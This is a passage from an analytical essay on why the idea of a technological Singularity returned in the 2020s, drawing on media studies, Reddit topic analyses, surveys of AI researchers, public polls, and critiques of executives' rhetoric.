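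Among the roughly 80 clusters that Anthis and colleagues chose to publish, "singularity" appears in one, from Twitter, alongside "take over", "destroy", "utopia" and "wipe out". It does not appear in any of the newspaper clusters, which cover topics such as chips, self-driving cars, bias and lost jobs. "AGI" and "superintelligence" do not appear in any cluster. They listed only the five words closest to the centre of each cluster, so a missing word could still be fairly common in the articles. But if the Singularity had been a leading theme of newspaper coverage before mid-2024, it would probably have appeared.

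The study ends too early to cover the announcements of 2026, and it does not count stories by keyword. A keyword count could mislead, because many stories about Navier–Stokes in autumn 2026 used "singularity" in its mathematical sense. The way journalists introduced the word gives limited evidence of how familiar it was. In August 2026, Axios still described the Singularity as something "once confined to science fiction" and defined it. This suggests that journalists could not assume readers knew the term, as they could by then with ChatGPT.

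### Do ordinary users talk about a singularity?

People on r/ChatGPT, the largest forum for people who use AI, mostly do not discuss the singularity. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people from December 2022 to November 2025. They used software to identify recurring topics without a preset list, and a language model then assigned posts to them. None of the topics they describe is about a singularity. The closest is predictions about AI's future development and abilities, which fell from 5.6% of posts in January 2023 to 1.7% in November 2025. Scenarios of social collapse or threats to human existence accounted for between 1% and 2%.

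Complaints about error messages and technical problems rose from 3.0% of posts to 7.2% over the same period, and posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% to 3.0%. Claims or questions about whether the AI was conscious, the subject that made Blake Lemoine famous in 2022, were more common than posts about whether AI would end the world, and peaked at 2.8% in April 2025.

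Dai and colleagues call this process "domestication". People post about whatever seems new or upsetting, so they stop discussing a technology's future once they are used to it. Many may have come to take rapid progress for granted, as Altman said they would in "The Gentle Singularity", so the decline does not show that fewer people expected it. People who enjoyed speculating could also go to r/singularity, which gained more than three million members while predictions on r/ChatGPT became less common.

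The topics discussed on a forum can also change because different people have joined. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) studied 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million people in 117 countries during its first two months, and inferred people's occupations from their profiles. Those whose jobs required programming or mathematics tended to join the discussion early and be enthusiastic, while those who wrote for a living tended to join later and be more sceptical. The overall tone became more critical mainly because sceptics joined, and much less because the early enthusiasts changed their minds.

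National culture mattered too. People in more individualistic countries joined early, as the researchers had predicted. They were also more negative, although the researchers had expected them to be more positive.

Something similar seems to have happened on r/singularity. Notifier lists several breakaway forums, one of which calls itself a "pro-singularity, pro-AI alternative" to r/singularity and other forums that had become "overpopulated". Another, which bans "decels" (people who want AI development to slow down), had 30,911 members in January 2026, less than 1% of r/singularity's total. So the typical member of r/singularity was probably more of a believer when the forum had about 50,000 members than today, and the seventyfold growth in membership almost certainly overstates the growth in belief.

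People who worked in AI had different worries from the users of r/ChatGPT. Anthis and colleagues also held 30 interviews with them in 2021 and 27 in 2023. The interviewees disagreed about whether AI should follow rules written by experts or learn from data at enormous scale, whether it is a tool or something more like a colleague, and whether development should slow down or speed up. The last of these is also the main political question about the Singularity, but most interviewees approached it through concerns about bias, jobs and the power of large companies.

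They did complain about the pace. In 2023, a manager who worked on AI policy was asked what he expected from AI and replied, "I'm having a little bit of difficulty thinking beyond the weekend". A data scientist in her fifties said that skills became antiquated overnight. Jack Clark's test for the Singularity is whether people can keep up, and by that test these two might have declared it three years before he did. People in a fast-moving field often feel left behind, so the feeling is weak evidence that anything unprecedented is happening.

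### What AI researchers think of the intelligence explosion

In three surveys, researchers have judged how likely the argument for Good's loop is to be correct. In the first, conducted by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2016 and reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29% thought it likely or quite likely to be correct. The team repeated the question in 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the results.

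| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Chance of explosive technological progress within 2 years of human-level AI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than people within 2 years of human-level AI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

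These answers changed little over a period that includes GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. But between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' median date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, from about 2060 to about 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that their date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT seems to have persuaded researchers that human-level AI would come sooner, without changing their minds about what would happen after that.

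The figures are less reliable than they look. The first question offered five broad ranges, and the median stays at 41–60% unless more than half the answers fall on one side of that range. The share who thought the argument likely could therefore have risen from 29% to 49% without changing the median in the table. Only 299 people answered that question in 2023, and only 15% of the researchers invited took part in the survey. The wording also made agreement easy, since respondents only had to accept that the loop "could" make progress more than ten times faster within five years. When asked how likely explosive progress was within two years, respondents gave a median answer of 20%.

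The surveyed AI researchers date human-level AI to 2047 but the automation of all jobs to 2116, which is odd because the first would seem to make the second possible. Companies might take time to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a long delay. The survey team treats such gaps as a sign that a question's wording affects the answer, and warns that knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting it. Changes between surveys with the same wording are more trustworthy than any single date.

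Judging by its blog, AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, had not published an update on the question by January 2026. That is unfortunate, because opinion apparently shifted soon afterwards. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that focuses on AI, wrote that after a period of scepticism in 2025, many experts "suddenly began predicting that an intelligence explosion was imminent" in early 2026. The charity did not say how many, and the experts it follows are not a random sample.

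In late 2025, Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted the predictions of Amodei and Musk with the more cautious views of an expert panel assembled by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. But a critic pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that the institute had instead asked the experts to predict what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events at the end of 2030. An expert who thought rapid progress impossible, but expected a fifth of the panel to see it anyway, would have answered 20%, so the 23% figure is a rough guide at best.

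*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. They were divided about whether recursive improvement was possible, when it might happen and how dangerous it would be. According to the paper, one of the largest machine-learning conferences of 2026 was holding a workshop on recursive self-improvement.

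Academic interest had grown. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), an online copy of an article about a survey from 2012 and 2013, described general AI as "merely a long-term guiding idea" for most research of that time. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues put Good's scenario in the title of their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its 22 authors included Hinton, Bengio, Clark, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Researchers of this rank would once have risked ridicule for taking the subject so seriously. Their authorship shows that the question has become respectable, but it does not show how many other researchers expect an intelligence explosion.

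### Public worry and public belief

Polls show that Americans are uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 under the title "Most adults think AI is developing too fast", 64% held that view and 8% said AI was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026, 70% said AI was likely to reduce the number of jobs. Respondents could give either answer for reasons unrelated to a singularity, such as concern about children using AI to write their homework in the first case.

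People may not want to rely on AI alone even for a task they accept it does better than a human. Quinnipiac also asked who should read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Only 3% wanted to rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both and 14% wanted just the human.

Questions about human extinction come closer to the fears of Yudkowsky and Hinton, but the results depend heavily on the wording. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's November article "No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI". YouGov asked whether people were concerned that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race, and 41% said they were, although "a technology" could also mean nuclear weapons. About twice as many were concerned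 about misinformation (84%) and privacy (83%).

The number falls again when the question is about likelihood instead of concern. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 2% both expected extinction and ranked AI that high. Some of the other voters who expected extinction may have felt that politicians could do nothing about it, but most probably did not expect it in the way they expected ordinary events in their own lives.

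Pollsters have seldom asked directly whether machines will surpass human intelligence, the premise from which Good and Vinge both started. One exception is a Yahoo survey of 1,770 American adults, carried out by YouGov in October 2025. Android Central reported that 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". The article's headline was that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. If both claims are right, at least a tenth of the respondents must have thought both outcomes likely.

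That is not necessarily a contradiction, since a machine does not have to be smarter than people to kill them, especially if other people use it as a weapon. So fear of AI does not show belief in the Singularity. The Yahoo survey also came before AI proved the theorems of 2026, and some of the 61% may have changed their minds since.

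## Why the idea came back: competing explanations

There are four competing explanations for why the Singularity moved from futurists' forums to the public statements of company heads. The simplest is that machines did things that careful people had not expected, and those people changed their minds. Critics of the industry point to incentives, because companies gain money, staff and authority by saying AGI is coming. Others see an old religious story of catastrophe and redemption, retold in technical language. Historians attribute it to habit, since people have been predicting an unstoppable technological transformation for more than a century.

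All four could be partly true, but they predict different histories.

| Explanation | When interest should rise | Who should change their minds | What should follow a disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | After surprising results | People with nothing to gain, including former sceptics | Forecasts move later, then earlier if results improve |
| Incentives | When companies need money or face regulation | People with a stake in AI | The promise becomes vaguer or more distant |
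| Religious pattern | When people are anxious or hopeful, whatever machines can do | People looking for meaning or an escape from death | Believers reinterpret the event so that the prophecy still holds |
| Habit | Whenever a new technology spreads quickly | Each generation, about its own machines | Interest collapses and returns with the next technology |

The results from GPT-3 to the proofs of 2026 support the evidence explanation, while support for the other three comes mostly from studies of how people talk.

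### What companies gain by describing AGI

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argued that talk of AGI differs from ordinary hype, which surrounds a product and fades when people try it. "Deep hype" relies on a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined date. Nobody can check that promise, so attention and investment can continue for years. Working from statements and documents by AGI's leading advocates, Belsunces Gonçalves listed nine uncertainties that leave the promise unresolved. Four concern the technology: what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

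AI has certainly attracted large investments. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and in April 2025 OpenAI arranged to raise up to $40 billion, the largest funding round ever for a private technology company. The term AGI is also vague. According to press reports that Belsunces Gonçalves cites, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define it financially, as AI that generates at least $100 billion in profits.

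This theoretical paper does not test whether vaguer promises attract more money. Belsunces Gonçalves does claim that AGI, like nuclear fusion, always seems just out of reach, and this can be checked, because forecast dates should then get later as the years pass. Elon Musk's did, from 2025 to 2026. But in 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and Ray Kurzweil has kept to 2029 since 1999. If AGI had always seemed equally far away, the expected date would now be fifteen years later than in Legg's forecast. Belsunces Gonçalves also concedes that the scaling laws and ChatGPT's success made the vision more credible, which agrees with the evidence explanation.

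The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, argued that talk of AGI benefits the few companies that can afford enormous computing centres, because they can justify each new one by saying that AGI is close. It said such talk also gives politicians an excuse to leave present problems alone. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, argued for building more data centres despite their effect on the climate, because he thought AI was more likely than people to solve climate change. The institute also argued that warnings of extinction help the same companies by making flawed products sound all-powerful and encouraging a race with China.

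The AI Now Institute compared current plans for AGI to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on that programme, partly from fear of Japan, to achieve a general advance in machine intelligence, but it failed to meet its own goals. The institute argued that the programme, like current plans for AGI, depended on more computing power and data instead of a scientific breakthrough. The comparison is less convincing now, because the approach that failed in the 1980s worked in the 2020s. The institute also cited a survey from March 2025, in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is good evidence that most of the field did not share the companies' confidence at the time, but poor evidence about AI in late 2026, after working agents and a series of famous proofs.

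### Two studies of what executives write

Two researchers looked closely at the texts themselves. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, used a concept that Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim had developed in studies of government programmes such as nuclear power. A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared, publicly performed picture of a desirable future that a technology is supposed to bring. Barkett compared Sam Altman's "The Intelligence Age" with Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", which is about ten times as long, and found four moves in both:

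- The writer disclaims the part of the prophet and then plays it. Amodei complained of AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", and went on to forecast the end of most diseases.
- AGI appears as the next stage of history, when in fact particular companies and investors decided to build it. Altman went from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age" in two sentences.
- The writer admits that there are risks, but the admission changes nothing in the forecast.
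- The company seems necessary to the future described, although neither essay mentions revenue, investors or competitors.

Altman and Amodei run rival companies and had good reason to sound different. Barkett concluded that they sound alike at least partly because of the position their companies occupy, not only because of the two men's personalities or strategies.

A simpler possibility is that both men had seen the same scaling results and believed the same thing. Two essays are not enough to separate these causes, and Barkett had no comparable text by someone without a company. The method also makes it hard for a writer to avoid suspicion, because it treats boasting as prophecy and hedging as the first move on the list. Barkett answers that a genuine hedge would narrow the claims that follow, and that Amodei's does not. That seems too harsh, since Amodei rejected the idea of a transformation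 within days and gave reasons why biology would slow it down. Barkett does not argue that either man is wrong about AGI, or that readers believed them.

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, covered more people and tried to count. The "doctrine" is an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems. From a list of 19 executives and investors with the most power over AI, Pérez-Urbina chose the seven who had written most about its effects on society, and took two texts by each, published between 2017 and 2025. Every relevant sentence received a code. Let P be the weighted number of sentences per thousand words that support the doctrine, and A the number that oppose it. Then

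adherence = P − A

balance = min(P, A) / (P + A)

Suppose a 2,000-word text has six sentences that call technology the engine of progress and four that put efficiency first. The first kind counts double and the second counts once, so the score per 1,000 words is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. If dismissive replies to critics add 2, P is 10. If A is 5, adherence is 10 − 5 = 5 and balance is 5 / (10 + 5) = 0.33, where 0.5 would be perfectly even.

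The scores varied widely. Marc Andreessen's manifesto was among the most one-sided texts and acknowledged no concerns, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on his company's safety policy scored near the opposite end. The other 13 texts all acknowledged some risk, then offered a technical fix or a reason to carry on. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. Sundar Pichai of Google, for example, leaned slightly against the doctrine when writing about regulation in 2020 and strongly towards it when writing about innovation in 2025.

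But Pichai's two texts had different subjects, and Pérez-Urbina warns that with only two texts per author, a change of subject looks the same as a change of mind. Another problem is that the scoring counts a proposed technical remedy for a risk double in favour of the doctrine, so a safety researcher who suggested a better way to test models would score as a believer in technology's supremacy.

Pérez-Urbina's study is most useful for comparing the explanations when it accounts for why the later texts were more enthusiastic. Although the study is about ideology in the executives' language, it names technical breakthroughs among the causes, along with commercial competition, rivalry with China and a reaction against the safety warnings of early 2023. Eighteen of the 19 executives had not signed that spring's letter calling for a pause.

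Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, made a similar point using different evidence: the websites of six chatbots, statements by prominent technology figures and New York Times coverage from November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis argues that hype depends on an innovation to set it off and on excited journalists, cooperative politicians and a willing audience, as well as on people who promote the technology. Bareis also says that the promoters are indifferent to whether what they say is true rather than lying. Nobody can establish that from newspaper articles, and it describes Geoffrey Hinton poorly. Bareis suggests denying such people a platform without debating whether their claims are plausible. Anyone who had followed that advice in 2024 would have ignored some forecasts that turned out to be roughly right.

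### Catastrophe and redemption

The comparison with religion is older than the present boom. In 2008, Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, described the books of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil as apocalyptic. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) set out the apocalyptic pattern in six steps and applied it to AGI. First, the world is in a bad state because human bodies and minds are limited. Second, a prophecy announces that AI will free us. Third, a time of trials follows, in which people lose their jobs. Fourth, everything is at stake because a superintelligence might destroy us. Fifth, a saviour intervenes, who is the researcher who makes the machine share our values. Sixth, paradise arrives, with abundance and perhaps life without a body. In the Christian version, Thelot matches the deceptive superintelligence to the Antichrist.

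The comparison with religion fits well, and some believers have encouraged it. Fisher and Severini (2025) recall in *Making AI Inevitable* that when a documentary maker asked Kurzweil whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet." Thelot concludes from the resemblance that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties, but this does not follow. The fear of nuclear war has the same six steps, from a world of wars through the physicists' warning to arms treaties and lasting peace, and nuclear weapons exist. A belief can resemble a religion and still be true, so we can only judge it by examining the reasons for it.

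Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 dates on which somebody expected the world to end. The list is a fair reason to discount a prophet who relies mainly on conviction. But the failure of every prediction on it is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. Thelot's question about who would be saved matters whether or not the Singularity comes. If the benefits go to people who can pay for them, it is misleading to say that they go to "humanity".

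Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres looked into the idea's origins and coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements. *TESCREAL*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, lists them as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Several were part of the Singularity's earlier history. Cosmism looks forward to minds spreading through the universe, and longtermism is the view that effects on the far future deserve great moral weight. In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres traced the values behind the pursuit of AGI to British and American eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, a leading eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957.

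Gebru and Torres argue that racism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the movement talks of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test, instead of a machine meant to do everything. Globaia's guide to their paper adds that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to the ideologies it describes, and that not everyone linked to those ideologies holds all the views.

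There is a lot of evidence for this account as a history of particular people. Eliezer Yudkowsky came from the Extropians' mailing list, and DeepMind's founders spoke at his institute's conference. This history helps to explain why some companies made AGI their goal when most researchers considered it an embarrassment. But the origins of a claim don't show whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who did much to create modern statistics, were also eugenicists, and that doesn't make correlation coefficients less accurate. The account also explains the founders much better than the later converts. Few of the mathematicians who were startled by AI in 2026 had come to the subject through transhumanism.

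The science writer John Horgan has watched believers in the singularity for longer than most critics. As the token sceptic at the 2008 Singularity Summit, he debated Kurzweil and reminded the audience how little progress science had made against cancer and schizophrenia. He thought of the believers as a harmless cult whose members were too clever to worship God and so worshipped technology. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) wrote that he no longer found it funny, because ChatGPT had surprised him and because some of the richest men in the world now held versions of the belief and had influence with President Trump.

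In the 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, which Horgan recommends, Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, examines whether superintelligence, immortality and space colonies are possible and whether anyone should want them. In a talk that Horgan describes, Becker showed a clip of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, calling stasis humanity's greatest problem. Bezos argued that people would have to limit their numbers and energy use unless they moved into space. Becker also showed Altman saying that climate change would not be very hard to deal with once people had a powerful superintelligence. Horgan objects that AI's data centres are making the climate worse now. He sees the whole movement as an offshoot of capitalism, in which men with billions of dollars want more life as well as more money.

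Altman's answer deserves suspicion because it uses a hypothetical machine to excuse existing costs. The case is weaker as an argument against the Singularity itself. Horgan still maintained in 2025 that there had been no breakthroughs against cancer since the Summit, although drugs that release the immune system's brakes had by then given some patients with advanced melanoma many extra years. He remained a sceptic, but a technical result had persuaded him that the subject was serious.

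### An old forecast

In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "law of acceleration", based on how quickly the world's use of coal was doubling. He later extended it to thought, and by 1909 he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" no later than 2025. Fisher and Severini use Adams to show that the forecast is older than computers.

Adams's 1909 method was stranger than Kurzweil's. He supposed that the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. A mechanical phase of 300 years, ending in 1900, would lead to an electrical phase of about 17 years and a last phase of about four, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the end would come around 2025. But the result depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600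 is 60, so measured in months, the electrical phase lasts five years instead of 17.

In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) finds the same habit throughout 70 years of AI research. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's words into questions, and was dismayed when people credited it with empathy. In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus complained of reading every day that computers could play chess, translate languages and recognise patterns, and would soon take people's jobs. He was right that the newspapers were exaggerating, but computers later did the first three very well, and whether they will take people's jobs is now a serious question for economists. Repeated premature announcements show that people are bad at predicting when something will happen, but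 they are weak evidence that it never will.

Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute about AGI is mainly about history and philosophy, so expertise in computing cannot settle it. They divide it into three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and whether innovations will multiply faster than bottlenecks. If bottlenecks multiply faster, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth stays steady, and if innovations multiply faster, the result is a Singularity. People who expect AGI to transform society soon must be right on every question, and Fisher and Severini think this burden is heavier than most of them realise.

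An old belief can also return in a more respectable form. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts for his forecast dates. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey organisers had run. A later survey of a wider group of researchers gave dates more than a decade further off, which supports the suspicion that Bostrom's sample leaned towards believers.

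Sceptics also had a habit of fitting trends to a favoured curve. Theodore Modis, who had accused Kurzweil of mistaking S-curves for exponentials, fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet in 2005 and expected use to level off at about 72% of people. In the United States it has reached about 92%, according to Fisher and Severini. Some of what they treated as philosophy in January 2025 has since become easier to test. Checking a proof, for example, doesn't require a theory of biological intelligence. Their third question is still open, because it is essentially the dispute over whether automated research accelerates itself.

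### When interest rose, and who changed their minds

The timing suggests that evidence of AI's abilities did more than announcements to revive interest in the Singularity. Membership of r/singularity jumped after ChatGPT's release, and in 2026 it grew fastest in the month of the Navier–Stokes proof, not in the months when executives announced the Singularity. But ChatGPT's release also fits Bareis's account of hype. Specialists already knew of models much like it, and for most other people the new evidence was a free product that a company had chosen to release.

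Comparing AI with other technologies helps to separate the two explanations. In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta because it expected people to move much of their lives into virtual worlds, and it spent tens of billions of dollars on the idea. Cryptocurrency had charismatic leaders, a theory of history and many of the same investors as AI. Virtual worlds and cryptocurrency both got the publicity that the incentive explanation relies on, yet neither convinced people in other professions that their own work was about to change completely. Incentives were similar in all three cases, so they cannot explain why AI turned out differently.

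Money is an even weaker explanation for why some people changed their minds. Douglas Hofstadter had believed, based on his theory of the mind, that machines would need centuries to match the human mind. Paul Christiano had argued for years that takeoff would be slow before he warned of a fast one in November 2026. Mathematicians acknowledged AI's results while accusing OpenAI of taking credit for other people's work.

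Some people, on the other hand, gained from what they said. Altman, Musk and Stripe's founders all spoke of superintelligence or the Singularity around the time their companies were raising money or buying an AI business, so their statements deserve less weight. But a financial stake can result from a belief as well as cause it, since someone who expects AGI soon has good reason to join an AI company or invest in one. Leopold Aschenbrenner published his forecast and started his fund in the same month, which is consistent with either the belief or the financial stake coming first.

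Surveys of researchers give a clearer test of whether general excitement brought the idea back. After ChatGPT's release, researchers expected human-level AI much sooner, but their views on the intelligence explosion hardly changed, although general excitement should have changed both.

### After the disappointments

Earlier periods of enthusiasm for AI ended in what researchers call winters, when governments and investors withdrew their money, as they did after the failures of the 1980s. The habit explanation therefore predicted a collapse after late 2024, when larger models seemed to bring smaller gains, or after GPT-5's poor reception in August 2025. No collapse followed in either case. Reasoning models were already improving and OpenAI's revenue was growing fast, so investors had evidence of progress as well as promises.

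The forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their dates later and then, when programming agents improved, earlier again, as the evidence explanation predicts.

Some of the executives' statements look more like the religious pattern. The followers of William Miller, an American preacher, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When the day passed, some of them decided that the date was right but that Christ had instead begun a new ministry in heaven, where nobody on earth could see it. Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" similarly announced that the takeoff had started while daily life went on as before. Musk announced the Singularity the year after his first predicted date for AGI had passed without it. The resemblance isn't exact, since both men could point to programs that people were using. But they kept the dramatic word and lowered the standard for using it, and a belief can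 survive almost any outcome if its standard is lowered in this way.

### Why companies ask for limits

It seems odd for the leaders of AI companies to ask governments to restrain a coming superintelligence if their companies profit from the idea of it. The AI Now Institute answers that the warnings also advertise the product. There is some truth in this. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to speed up AGI, by interesting people in it and helping DeepMind raise money. Yudkowsky had not intended to speed it up, so the fact that a warning helps the industry does not show that its author meant it to.

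In 1993, Vinge argued instead that competitors would pursue superhuman intelligence whatever they feared, because it would bring such advantages. Fisher and Severini build on this and suggest that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. For example, two companies might each rank the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as racing alone, both slowing down, both racing, and slowing down alone. Each company then does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would prefer that both slowed down. Each company therefore has good reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone and to refuse to stop by itself.

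A company that wanted only to look responsible, or to burden smaller rivals, would also call for limits, so a general call is weak evidence of its motives. Its response to actual legislation is a better test. As Bareis points out, large technology companies lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. OpenAI also opposed the bill, but Anthropic judged after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Musk supported it, though his own company was then well behind the leaders. Amodei's later proposal for a waiting period would also burden his own company. The incentive explanation therefore fits some companies better than others.

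### How the explanations fit together

The explanations based on evidence and on incentives are harder to separate than their supporters suggest, because the promise of AGI attracted money that helped pay for the evidence. The scaling laws showed that better models would need much more computing power. Investors funded it years before the products earned much, partly because people like Altman described enormous potential rewards. The money bought chips for training better models, which made the next promise easier to believe. Critics who treat hype as the opposite of progress tend to miss that it can help make itself true. This does not work for every technology, as Meta's virtual worlds showed, because investment can fund experiments without determining their results.

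The ideological ancestry explains who was ready when GPT-3 appeared. A small group of people had been discussing machines that design machines for twenty years, and some of them had companies, foundations or large audiences. Without them, people might have seen the same results as better autocomplete for a while. The religious reading helps explain Kurzweil's hope of escaping death and how some believers treat a missed date, but it does little to explain why interest grew in 2023 and not in 2003.

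Technical results are enough to explain why many informed people came to expect human-level AI soon, and why some began to take Good's feedback loop seriously after seeing how much AI was speeding up research. They do not explain why several executives said in 2026 that the Singularity had already begun, since by most definitions it had not. The better explanations are that the speakers stood to gain from saying so, and that people have long tended, as Henry Adams did, to place history's turning point within their own lifetime or just beyond it.
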